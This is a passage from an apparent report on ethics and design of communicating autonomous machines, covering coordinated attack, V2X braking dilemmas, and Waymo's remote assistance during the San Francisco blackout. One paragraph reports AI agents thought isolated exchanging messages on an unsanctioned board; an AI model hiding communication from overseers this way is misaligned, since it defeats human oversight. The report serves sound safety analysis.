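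The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks the usual conclusion about the generals is too pessimistic. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), he argues that it would be bizarre for them to hold back after seventeen successful messages, and cites experiments in which people act after a few. He traces the problem to an assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, and shows that without it they can rationally attack after finitely many messages. This is persuasive about people but less helpful for two machines from one manufacturer that run the same known program. If that program requires certainty about the other machine, the designers will have to relax the requirement.

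### Accepting a small chance of failure

Engineers relax the requirement that machines always act together by accepting a small probability that one will act alone. Halpern and Moses note that this is achievable under suitable assumptions about message delivery. In the coordinated attack problem, for example, General A could send several copies of the message and attack regardless, while General B attacks if any copy arrives. If the channel loses each copy independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing all *n* copies is *pⁿ*. With a loss rate of one in ten, all three of three copies are lost once in a thousand attempts on average. In *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024), a braking car likewise repeats its warning.

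This calculation is weak because it assumes that copies are lost independently. Messages often fail because of congestion, and Halpern warns in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the probability of congestion is extremely difficult to characterise. Suppose the channel is completely blocked 1% of the time and otherwise loses one copy in ten. All three copies then fail in about 1.1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, because extra copies sent during a blockage are lost too. Yet the average loss rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. A reviewer should therefore ask how long the link's worst interruptions last as well as how many messages it loses on average. How much risk to accept depends on the harm if one machine acts alone, so the decision is ethical as well as technical.

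Variable delay causes a similar difficulty even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses imagine a message with no timestamp that takes either no time or exactly ε seconds to arrive. The sender must wait ε seconds before knowing that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell which delay occurred, so it must wait a further ε before knowing that the sender knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, and common knowledge is never reached. If the two share a perfect clock and the message is timestamped, its sending becomes common knowledge ε seconds later. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but many tasks only require machines to act within a short interval of one another. This is a good reason to timestamp every message and record how much the delay varies.

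In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a more permissive definition of common knowledge, under which each party can have it at a different time, the sender on sending and the receiver on receipt. A note that takes a pigeon seven or eight hours to deliver can become common knowledge under this definition, provided that pigeons always arrive. The definition allows for uncertain delay, but it does not make common knowledge possible over a radio link that may lose the message.

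The generals are also assumed to be honest, but a designer cannot assume this of every machine on a public road. Halpern describes a related problem, Byzantine agreement, in which some participants may lie or collude. Even with a shared clock, the honest participants can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all participants are faulty. A group therefore needs at least four cars to tolerate one liar. Unforgeable digital signatures ease this limit because a liar can no longer misreport what another car said.

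### What the messages expose

The messages that help machines coordinate also contain information about people. A private car that broadcasts its position several times a second helps nearby cars brake in time, but anyone with enough receivers can also use the broadcasts to work out where its owner lives. Encryption is not much use because cars with no prior contact need to read each other's warnings. Signatures can make the exposure worse, since an eavesdropper can also use them to identify the sender. One remedy is to give each car a series of temporary identities. But if nobody can connect these to the car, investigators cannot trace the sender of a false warning after a crash. The specification should state who holds the record linking temporary identities to cars, and when they may open it.

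A robotaxi's video shows people who never chose to deal with the company. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, lists the recommendations of an expert group on which he served. They include safeguarding informed consent, protecting individuals at group level, and informing pedestrians as well as users about data collection and their rights. But a pedestrian who has been informed has not necessarily consented, and somebody crossing in front of a robotaxi has no practical way to refuse. The operator could blur faces before sending the video, but a supervisor may need to see whether a road worker is looking at the car. A reasonable compromise is to send clear video only while a supervisor is helping and to delete it soon afterwards, unless there has been an accident. Pictures of people on American streets may also leave the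 country, since The Star reports that two of Waymo's four centres are in the Philippines.

The purchasing team poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Forwarding every email in full would help the later agents spot fraud but would also copy the supplier's private remarks and telephone numbers into more logs. Forwarding only the sender's address and the account details would probably be enough.

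### Where the drawing goes wrong

A drawing made from the specification shows the links the designers intended, which may differ from the channels that messages can actually take. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents thought to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Two agents that can edit the same file also have a link, even if nobody gave them a messaging tool. A reviewer should make a second drawing from access permissions, shared storage and records of network traffic, then investigate every arrow that appears in only one of the two drawings.

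An arrow can also be labelled with the wrong authority. If a car follows advice that it should have rejected, an arrow labelled "advice" is in practice a command. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office says that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. Markey was preparing legislation on remote assistance, so his office was not neutral, but a reviewer ought to check whether the vehicles do reject such advice.

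Separate arrows may depend on the same equipment. If a robotaxi's two mobile connections use the same mast, one power cut can disable both. A connection can also work when nobody is free to answer. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, including the Event Response Team. If all suitable staff are busy, the next car to ask for help has no supervisor. The drawing should therefore record how long a car may have to wait for a person, as well as how long its message takes to arrive. Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards for a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel than for one with a human backup on board, who could take over during the wait.

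## Deriving the ethical questions, with three braking cars as the example

The autonomy rating and the diagram of links together show which ethical questions the designers must answer. The table pairs four levels of autonomy with four kinds of link and gives the main question for each pair. In the first column, the machine exchanges no messages, so any human involved is inside it or beside it. A central service is a computer that many machines depend on, such as the one that sends a fleet's robotaxis to their passengers.

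| | No link | Link to a remote human | Links between machines | Link to a central service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | Can the person foresee what the choice will do? | Is the remote person's picture recent and complete enough to decide on? | How far may the person rely on reports from other machines? | May the service choose which options the person sees? |
| Human approves | Does the person have the time and information to refuse? | What may the machine do while it waits for an answer? | Does approving one machine's action also approve what the others do in response? | May one approval cover every machine that the service controls? |
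| Machine decides while watched | When should the person step in? | Who answers for harm that happens before the supervisor can react? | Who watches the combined effect if each supervisor watches one machine? | If the service and the supervisor disagree, which should the machine obey? |
| Machine alone | How should the machine weigh harm to different people? | What must the machine report, and how soon? | Whose harm should the machines accept together, and which messages should they trust? | Who answers if one wrong instruction makes every machine err at once? |

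The table works better for single decisions than for whole systems. When a robotaxi asks for approval of a route around roadworks, the decision belongs in the second row under "link to a remote human", and the designers must settle what the car may do while it waits. If the connection then drops, the decision moves to the bottom left, where the car has to weigh the harms itself. The purchasing agents that pay the fraudster are in the bottom row under "links between machines", and the fraud succeeds because nobody settled which messages the agents should trust.

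The three braking cars belong in that same cell. They are a good example because their physics is simple enough to show exactly how a message changes the available choices.

### Where each car stops

Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, analyse three self-driving cars in one lane. V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", is radio communication between a vehicle and anything around it. Car 1 leads at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). Car 2 follows 12 metres behind at 18 m/s, and car 3 is 10 metres behind car 2 at 20 m/s. Car 1 meets an obstacle and brakes at once. Car 2 starts braking after 0.5 seconds and car 3 after 0.8 seconds. Cars 1 and 3 brake as hard as they can, at 6 m/s², losing 6 m/s of speed every second. Car 2 can brake at up to 7 m/s² but can also brake more gently.

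The paper gives general formulas for the safe range of braking, but in this case the stopping positions give the same answer. A car with speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *t* and slows at a rate *a* travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Measured from car 2's position when the emergency begins, and ignoring the lengths of the cars:

- Car 1 stops at 12 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 45.3 metres.
- Car 3 needs to stop at −10 + 20 × 0.8 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 39.3 metres.
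- Car 2 stops at 18 × 0.5 + 18²/2*a* = 9 + 162/*a* metres.

Car 2 must stop somewhere between 39.3 and 45.3 metres, so 162/*a* must lie between 30.3 and 36.3. Nobody collides if it brakes at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s². (Cars can also touch before they stop, but at these rates they stay apart throughout.)

Braking at its maximum of 7 m/s², car 2 stops at 32.1 metres. Car 3 needs another 7.2 metres, so it hits car 2 from behind. Yet full braking looks like the best choice for car 2 if one considers only the car and the obstacle in front of it. If all three cars brake fully, as most people expect in an emergency, they cause a collision that gentler braking by one of them would have prevented.

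### How a late message creates a dilemma

Sidorenko and colleagues keep the delays fixed in this example. The figures below come from repeating their calculation for this report, with car 3 starting to brake later, as if its warning had taken longer to arrive.

| Car 3 starts braking after | Car 3 needs to stop at | Room left for car 2 | Safe braking for car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 39.3 m | 6 m | 4.46 to 5.34 m/s² |
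| 0.9 s | 41.3 m | 4 m | 4.46 to 5.01 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 43.3 m | 2 m | 4.46 to 4.72 m/s² |
| 1.1 s | 45.3 m | None | None |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay carries car 3 another two metres. At 1.1 seconds, car 3 can stop no earlier than the point where car 1 stops, which leaves no room for car 2 however it brakes. If car 2 brakes at a constant rate, the limit is slightly lower, at about 1.095 seconds, because car 3 touches car 2 while both are still moving.

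Delaying the message by three-tenths of a second has removed the harmless option and created a dilemma in which somebody must be hit. The road, the brakes and the cars' moral principles are the same as before. Whoever decided how much delay to tolerate on the radio link therefore made part of the ethical decision, probably without thinking of it as ethical.

A message can also arrive on time and be wrong. Suppose car 3 reports that it can brake at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes manage only 5. Its stopping point is then at 46 metres, beyond car 1, so a collision is again unavoidable. This is worse than the late message in one respect, because car 2 has no sign of a problem and will carry out a plan that it calculates to be safe.

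Simulations support the idea that wrong messages are especially dangerous. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is recognisably old, information that looks fresh but is false, and information that never existed because a nearby vehicle has no radio. They ran 50 scenarios with communication faults, some deliberately weak or badly timed, and only seven caused a safety failure at the first attempt. The driving software could detect or tolerate most missing and late messages, but false information that looked current was more likely to change what the car did. The software in these tests followed simplified rules, so the proportions may not carry over to real cars. The reason for the difference should still apply, because a timestamp shows a message's age but not whether its contents are true.

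### When somebody must be hit

The paper's second case reduces the gaps to 5 and 7 metres and keeps the same speeds and delays. Car 1 now stops at 38.3 metres and car 3 needs to stop at 42.3, so car 2 has no safe place to stop, and its braking determines only which car hits which.

| Car 2's braking | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 4.14 m/s² | Car 2 hits car 1; car 3 escapes |
| 4.14 to 5.01 m/s² | Car 2 hits car 1, then car 3 hits car 2 |
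| 5.01 to 6.62 m/s² | Car 3 hits car 2, then car 2 hits car 1 |
| Above 6.62 m/s² | Car 3 hits car 2; car 1 escapes |

(In one sentence of the paper, car 1 escapes *below* 6.62 m/s², but this is a slip, since it contradicts the paper's account of the collisions.) Car 2 is in a collision whatever it does.

To compare the outcomes, Sidorenko and colleagues use a measure of harm that they adapt from research on planning the path of a single car. If car 2 runs into car 1, the harm to car 1 is

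*H*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × Δ*v*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two cars and Δ*v* is their closing speed, the difference between their speeds just before impact. The lighter vehicle suffers more. When a four-tonne lorry runs into a one-tonne car at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the harm is 4 m/s to the car and 1 m/s to the lorry. The total harm is a weighted sum,

*H* = *W*₁*H*₁ + *W*₂*H*₂ + *W*₃*H*₃,

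where each weight *W* expresses how important a vehicle is. Setting two weights to zero protects one car at the expense of the others, and setting all three to 1 treats them equally. The paper explicitly declines to discuss the ethical principles for choosing the weights.

This is a large omission because the weights can settle the question. With equal weights, the harms to the two vehicles in a collision add up to their closing speed, since the two fractions of mass add up to 1. The paper's formulas give a closing speed of about 4.5 m/s if car 2 brakes just gently enough to spare car 3, and about 4.7 m/s if it brakes just hard enough to spare car 1. The physics narrows the choice to these two options, which are nearly tied. Equal weights slightly favour hitting car 1, but giving car 1 somewhat more weight than car 3 could reverse the answer.

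The sum also leaves out anybody who is not in one of the three vehicles. Car 1 may have braked because a child ran into the road. If car 2 hits car 1, the impact would push car 1 about 3.5 metres further forward, assuming three cars of equal mass, the paper's figure for how far cars rebound, and no loss of braking. The danger to the child is a strong reason to accept a collision between cars 2 and 3 instead.

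The decision to measure harm by closing speed rather than its square has moral consequences. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) squares the closing speed so that harm follows the energy of the impact. If every car has the same weight, one collision at 6 m/s is better than two at 4 m/s when harm is measured by closing speed (6 against 8), but worse when the speed is squared (36 against 32). The choice of measure, which an engineer could easily take for a technical detail, therefore determines whether a car should spread harm among more people to make the worst impact milder.

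Wang and colleagues also let car 2 vary its braking from moment to moment. They produced the braking plan with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. Car 2 follows the plan only if the plan's predicted harm is no greater than that of the best constant braking. They tested this on 10,000 random emergencies with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 metres. They chose these ranges because they expected the method to help most there.

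| Method for car 2 | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm (squared measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 94% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85% | 9.9 |
| Learned braking with the safeguard (two versions) | 59% and 60% | 5.7 and 5.6 |

The improvement is large, but the passengers of car 2 might not have agreed to how the program achieves it. In one test without the safeguard, a learned program made car 2 accelerate towards the braking car ahead before braking at full strength, which kept it further from car 3. Its passengers would be running a risk based on data received by radio, partly for the benefit of strangers behind them.

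Another test shows that fewer collisions can mean more harm. Wang and colleagues stopped training one program early. It caused collisions in 75% of emergencies, compared with 85% for constant braking, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.9. This program would rank above constant braking under a specification based only on the number of collisions. A specification should therefore state whether the aim is to reduce the number of collisions, their total severity, or the severity of the worst one.

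### What the cars tell one another, and when the plan fails

Car 2 needs a lot of information to choose how to brake. Sidorenko and colleagues suggest that every car broadcast its position and speed frequently, and its mass, type, braking capacity and importance less often. In an emergency, car 1 sends a warning every 100 milliseconds. The other cars begin braking at agreed times after the emergency starts, which allows for lost warnings. For a 1% chance that a necessary message does not arrive in time, the calculated delay is about 140 milliseconds for car 2 and 160 for car 3.

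These delays are far shorter than the 500 and 800 milliseconds in the numerical examples. Putting 140 and 160 milliseconds into the second case gives car 2 a safe range of 4.52 to 6.00 m/s², so nobody needs to be hit. (This is again a calculation from the paper's figures, not one of its results.) In that emergency, the radio could help most by delivering the warning quickly enough that the cars never have to compare one another's importance.

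The remaining 1% is a problem because the plan may make matters worse if only one car knows about the emergency. In their 2024 paper, Sidorenko and colleagues compare "normal" braking, in which cars 2 and 3 brake fully as soon as a warning reaches them, with "ethical" braking, in which they wait for the agreed times and car 2 brakes more gently. Under ethical braking, if the warning reaches only car 2, it brakes gently to make room for car 3, which has not begun to slow down. If the warning reaches only car 3, it waits for its agreed time even though car 2 will brake late and at full strength. The two generals problem shows that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make each car certain that the other will follow the plan. Sidorenko and colleagues therefore require that the expected harm of ethical braking, averaged over all the ways messages might fail, be no greater than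 that of normal braking.

In one of its examples, ethical braking reduces expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raises the probability of avoiding any accident from 15% to 94%. In a harder example, ethical braking makes a collision certain, while normal braking leaves a 1.8% chance that nobody collides. But ethical braking has an 88.7% chance of keeping total harm to 2 or less, compared with 1.8% for normal braking. Sidorenko and colleagues think it unreasonable to prefer normal braking for such a small chance of avoiding a collision. Most people would probably agree, though the limit of 2 is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

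A more serious weakness of their requirement is that it concerns only the total, so a plan could pass by greatly reducing the risk to cars 1 and 2 while raising the risk to car 3. The people in car 3 could fairly ask why their car should wait before braking. A stricter requirement would allow a plan only if it doesn't raise the expected harm to any car.

### Whether cooperation is the only ethical path

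The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls cooperative driving "the Only Ethical Path to Multi-Vehicle Safety". The paper argues that car 2 cannot choose well without knowing the other cars' masses, brakes, speeds and intentions, which it can learn only by radio. Sidorenko's 2024 thesis, *Cooperative Automated Driving for Enhanced Safety and Ethical Decision-Making*, likewise calls V2X essential for coordinated action that meets ethical criteria.

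Radar may show that car 3 is ten metres behind, but not how heavily it is loaded or when it will brake. Car 3 can send that information by radio. Radio can also carry a warning past a vehicle that blocks the view. Wu and colleagues simulated a line of three cars in which the third could neither see the leader nor receive its radio signal directly. When the middle car relayed the warning, the third braked about 1.5 seconds after the leader, and there were no collisions in ten runs. Without the relay, the third car waited about 3.5 seconds for visible evidence and crashed in seven of ten runs. When the middle car had no radio, nine runs ended in a crash.

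But a car can get some of the same information by other means. Wang and colleagues allow that on-board sensors may measure the distances, and according to the 2024 paper, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, might inform a car's own decisions. Car 2 could also brake only as hard as it must to stop safely behind car 1, a rule that requires no message from car 3. In the first example, braking at 4.6 m/s² leaves about a metre in front of car 2 and avoids a collision with car 3 if car 3 starts braking within about 1.04 seconds. The rule is fragile, since car 2 must judge car 1's braking accurately and has little margin for error. Still, it gives car 2 a reason to consider the car behind even without a radio link.

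*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the safety benefits are much greater when vehicles have both V2X radio and on-board, sensor-based driver assistance than when they have only one.

Keeping a longer distance may be the best alternative ethically. If car 3 had followed 17.2 metres behind car 2 instead of 10, car 2 could have braked at its full 7 m/s² without being hit, even with no message from car 3. The 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, calls for this kind of solution. Its fifth rule requires designers to use every available technical option to prevent dilemmas from arising. According to the 2024 paper, however, excessive gaps are impractical because they reduce how much traffic a road can carry. That is a fair point, but it means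 that choosing a short gap is choosing to accept some danger in return for convenience. The thesis presents smaller gaps at the same level of safety as a benefit of radio. An operator who uses the radio to shorten the gaps gives up some of the protection the radio could have provided.

Cooperation is therefore one of several ethical paths. A narrower version of the claim holds. Once a collision is unavoidable, cars that intend to minimise their combined harm need information that sensors cannot fully supply. Even then, communication supplies only the facts, and three cars could exchange perfect data and use it to protect whichever owner had paid most.

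### The trouble with broadcasting importance

Broadcasting a car's importance, as proposed, would break the Commission's ninth rule if that importance depended on who is inside the car. The rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age or gender, when an accident is unavoidable, and it also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Such a broadcast would also reveal something about the passengers to strangers.

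However, importance need not depend on personal characteristics. A regulator might give an ambulance a higher weight because patients are waiting for it, or a bus because it carries forty people. The ambulance's weight seems compatible with the ban on personal distinctions, since it depends on the vehicle's function. The bus is a harder case because counting passengers comes close to offsetting victims against one another. The Commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify.

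Setting every weight to 1 and removing importance from the messages would help, and it would also stop owners from exaggerating their own importance, but it would not fully satisfy the Commission's condition. The equal-weight total in a collision is just the closing speed, which does not depend on the vehicles' masses, so the plan ignores the fact that people in a light car suffer more of the impact than people in a lorry. Owners of small cars could reasonably say that the program does not reduce their risk equally.

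The Commission's position is also less settled than it appears from its rules. It refused to let a machine sacrifice one person to save several others, but could not agree on what to do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. The second braking case resembles that unresolved situation more than the classic trolley problem, since all three cars are in danger before car 2 chooses. The prohibition on offsetting also mainly concerns deaths and serious injuries, so it may not apply to a low-speed collision. A specifier therefore cannot settle the weights by citing the ninth rule, and somebody has to choose them, publish the reasons and take responsibility for the result.

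### Four tests for an ethical framework

The table gives four tests of whether a method of machine ethics will work for communicating machines. Reading across it shows what communication links add, and reading down it shows what changes as humans become less involved.

A framework has to evaluate joint action, because the questions in the column for links between machines are about what several machines do together. With the gaps at 12 and 10 metres, a framework meets this requirement if it can rule out the combination in which all three cars brake at their maximum. A framework that can evaluate only car 2's options, treating car 3 as a moving obstacle, does not meet it.

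A framework also has to handle faulty messages, because in every column except the first, decisions depend on information that the machine or person deciding did not gather directly. It passes if it specifies what the machine should do when a message is late, false or missing. For car 2, it must specify how far to trust car 3's report about its brakes and what to assume about a car that sends nothing.

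The third test is whether a framework can handle changes of autonomy. A machine can move from one row to another in the middle of a task, as the robotaxi does when its connection drops. A framework passes if its rules cover both the new row and the move itself, including what the car should do with an instruction it received just before the connection failed. A framework that assumes a fixed level of autonomy may handle each row very well but have no rules for the move between them.

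The last test, traceable responsibility, comes from comparing opposite corners of the table. At the top left, one person decides with the evidence in front of them, while at the bottom right nobody chooses at the moment of action, and the machine's maker, its operator and the owner of the central service have all influenced the result. The Commission expects accountability to shift from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the bodies responsible for infrastructure, policy and law. It also wants a stored record of how a driver and a car divided responsibility. A framework passes if an investigator can use its records to connect each part of an outcome with a person or organisation. After a collision between the three cars, the investigator would need to find out who set the gap, who accepted the delay, who supplied the figure for car 3's brakes and who chose the weights.

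## Setting the human supervisor's role and the rules for a lost link

A person should answer some of the questions in the table. For example, a robotaxi's maker may decide that a human should judge whether a road worker's wave means "go" or "stop". But a supervisor may have no real control if the picture on the screen is out of date, dozens of other cars are ahead in the queue, or the connection fails. The specifier has to decide what the supervisor must be able to see and do, how many machines one person can supervise, and what each machine should do when no answer comes.

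### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a common standard for the supervisor's role. It came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill someone wrongly and leave nobody responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) restates it as two design requirements, building on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons.

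The first requirement, tracking, is that the system should be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that an investigator should always be able to trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and recognises their responsibility for it. Both requirements are necessary, but the paper does not claim that they are sufficient.

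Neither condition requires a person at a screen. A robotaxi could meet both without a communication link if it gives way to ambulances because its engineers wanted it to, and if those engineers know its limits. A supervisor who presses "approve" without looking may not help to meet either condition.

A supervisor can even make tracking worse. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Presumably everyone wanted the car to stop for schoolchildren, but it followed the assistant's message instead of the sign. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence. Waymo does not require one for its overseas remote staff, who make up half of the total.

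Latency weakens tracking because the supervisor's reasons apply to a scene that has already changed. Markey's office questioned seven companies. Those that gave an average one-way delay reported figures from 100 milliseconds to 300 or more, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. At Motional, messages take 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 to return, so most of the delay comes before the supervisor sees anything. Research cited by the office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour but gave no latency figures. Delay also complicates tracing, because an investigator needs to know what the supervisor saw when they answered, and that may differ from what was happening in the street. The log should therefore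 record when the car took each picture as well as when the reply arrived.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, limits how much information the supervisor and the system can exchange. On a narrow link, the video may be too coarse to show a road worker's hand signal. The supervisor's reply may also be limited to yes or no, with no way to add a condition such as "only until the ambulance arrives." This weakens tracing because the person who gave the approval never had the information to understand what they were approving.

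A heavy workload does similar damage even when the connection is perfect. A tired supervisor with a long queue answers late or without much thought, so the car no longer responds to that person's reasons. The supervisor's name will still be in the log, and they may take the blame for a staffing level that somebody else chose.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes what happened to its robotaxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, a car asks staff to confirm its choice before it proceeds. With so many signals out at once, these requests spiked and created a backlog, and cars waiting for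 answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative who told the state regulator that cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That may be accurate, but the length of the ambulance's delay matters more than the number of instances.

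The number of cars that stalled is less certain. The transportation authority counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* puts the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports almost 1,600 *stoppages*, so the authority's figure probably counts some cars more than once.

Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three explanations: the cars may have lost contact, they may have rejected everything the staff suggested, or the company may have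 had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He warned that bad queuing can cause far worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account supports the last explanation but does not rule out that the others contributed.

Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front of a blocked line is fiftieth in the queue for help, staff may answer 49 requests without getting any car moving. A control room that treats each car as independent will answer requests in the wrong order, even if each answer is good.

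Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described further training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, claims the company can provide more remote assistance as demand rises. He also denied that having staff in the Philippines had made any difference during the blackout.

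City officials could not check much of this. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, or to say when capacity would increase. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one person for every 43 vehicles, but this does not show how many of the cars were on the road. All seven companies also refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Legislation announced by Markey's office would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report on their operations. Reporting is the most urgent of these if it includes how often cars send requests for help, because nobody can judge a staffing level without that figure.

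### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

To see why the rate of requests matters so much, suppose an operator has 300 cars on the road and ten staff. Each request takes one person one minute to answer, and the car stands still from when it sends the request until it gets the answer.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving. About five requests arrive every minute and the staff can handle ten, so someone is usually free to answer at once. At any moment, about five cars are standing still, under 2% of the fleet.

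Then the power fails, and each car requests help once every six minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, each would complete a cycle of driving and getting help in seven minutes, and the staff would receive 43 requests a minute. They can still handle only ten, so the queue grows until the cars still moving make only ten requests a minute. At one request per six minutes of driving, that means 60 cars are moving and 240, or 80% of the fleet, are at a standstill. The staff release ten cars a minute, so each stop lasts about 24 minutes. If the change is sudden, half the fleet is at a standstill within about six minutes.

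The staff reach their limit when each car requests help once every 29 minutes of driving, only about twice the ordinary rate. At the ordinary rate they are idle half the time, so the operator might well conclude that it has too many staff.

| Change during the outage | Share of cars standing still | Time to resolve a request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 24 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 60% | 9 minutes |
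| Cars ask half as often | 60% | 18 minutes |
| Twice the staff, and cars ask half as often | 20% | 3 minutes |
| Staff spend 15 seconds on each request | 20% | 1.5 minutes |

(These are averages. In practice, requests come in bursts, so queues start to form before the staff reach their limit.)

Of the possible remedies, spending only 15 seconds on each request does the most damage to meaningful human control, because a supervisor can do little more than press "yes" in that time. But it costs nothing and clears the roads fastest, so with 240 cars at a standstill, everyone in the control room will feel pressure to work that way. The specification should therefore set out what a supervisor has to look at before approving each kind of request, and it should forbid managers from relaxing these requirements in an emergency.

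A better response is to reduce the number of cars. If each car makes a request every six minutes, ten staff can keep up with at most 70 cars. The operator would have to send the other 230 to the kerb as soon as the request rate began to climb, while they could still get there unaided. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over, but by then many were already stuck. Axios reports that San Francisco's mayor had called the chief executive to ask him to take the cars off the road.

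### What the machine should do when no answer comes

A waiting car is in much the same position whether the queue is full or the connection is dead, so it needs a fallback that covers both. Four fallbacks are common: a machine can stop where it is, continue its task and make its own decisions, return to a place or position that was safe, or act on the last instruction without making any new decisions. The table compares them for a robotaxi, a delivery drone and a surgical robot that a surgeon operates from another city, with a local team at the bedside.

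| Fallback | Robotaxi | Delivery drone | Remote surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Good at a kerb, dangerous in a junction or on a railway crossing | Hovering buys time until the battery runs low | Usually best, because the local team can take over |
| Continue | Reasonable if the car was only waiting for a confirmation | Reasonable over empty land if the drone can avoid other aircraft | Leaves surgical judgement to a robot, which the patient may never have agreed to |
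| Return | Backing out of a junction can clear it, but puts people behind at risk | Often best, if the route back is clear and the battery will last | Withdrawing the instruments is safe unless one of them is holding a blood vessel closed |
| Act on the last instruction | Safe for "pull in at the next lay-by", dangerous for "go now" | Safe for "land on that pad" if the pad is still clear | Risky even for part of a stitch, because the patient's body moves |

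Stopping is generally the cautious choice in surgery, but for vehicles it often shifts the risk to somebody else. If a robotaxi stops in a junction, its passenger may be safe while a patient waits for the ambulance stuck behind it. The designers have then protected a customer by endangering a stranger who never agreed to the risk. The drone's operator faces a similar choice, since the shortest way home may cross a crowded park. People on the ground gain little from the delivery, so it is fairer to accept a longer route and a greater risk of losing the drone.

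The right fallback also depends on how many machines are using it. A fallback that passes a test with one car may be unacceptable when many cars use it at once. One robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is a nuisance, but two hundred can block access to a hospital. The danger is greatest when one event causes all the failures. For example, a power cut can put out the traffic lights, flood the control room with requests and disable the phone masts at the same time.

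Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull off the road if they cannot reach staff in time, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The office objects that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without the advice it is waiting for. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum requirement for stopping places. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE level 3 rather than level 4. Planning the fallback in advance could meet the office's objection. For example, a robotaxi could enter a junction only if it can get out again without help, as a careful driver waits to enter a box junction until the exit is clear.

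Acting on the last instruction needs the tightest limits, because the reason for that instruction may no longer apply. A supervisor who approves a turn across traffic is relying on the gap visible at that moment. Each approval should therefore include an expiry time and the condition it depends on, such as "while the oncoming lane is empty", which the car can check with its own sensors. When the link returns, the car should report what it did while disconnected before it accepts new instructions, so that the supervisor doesn't base them on an outdated situation.

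### The lost-link clause in American weapons policy

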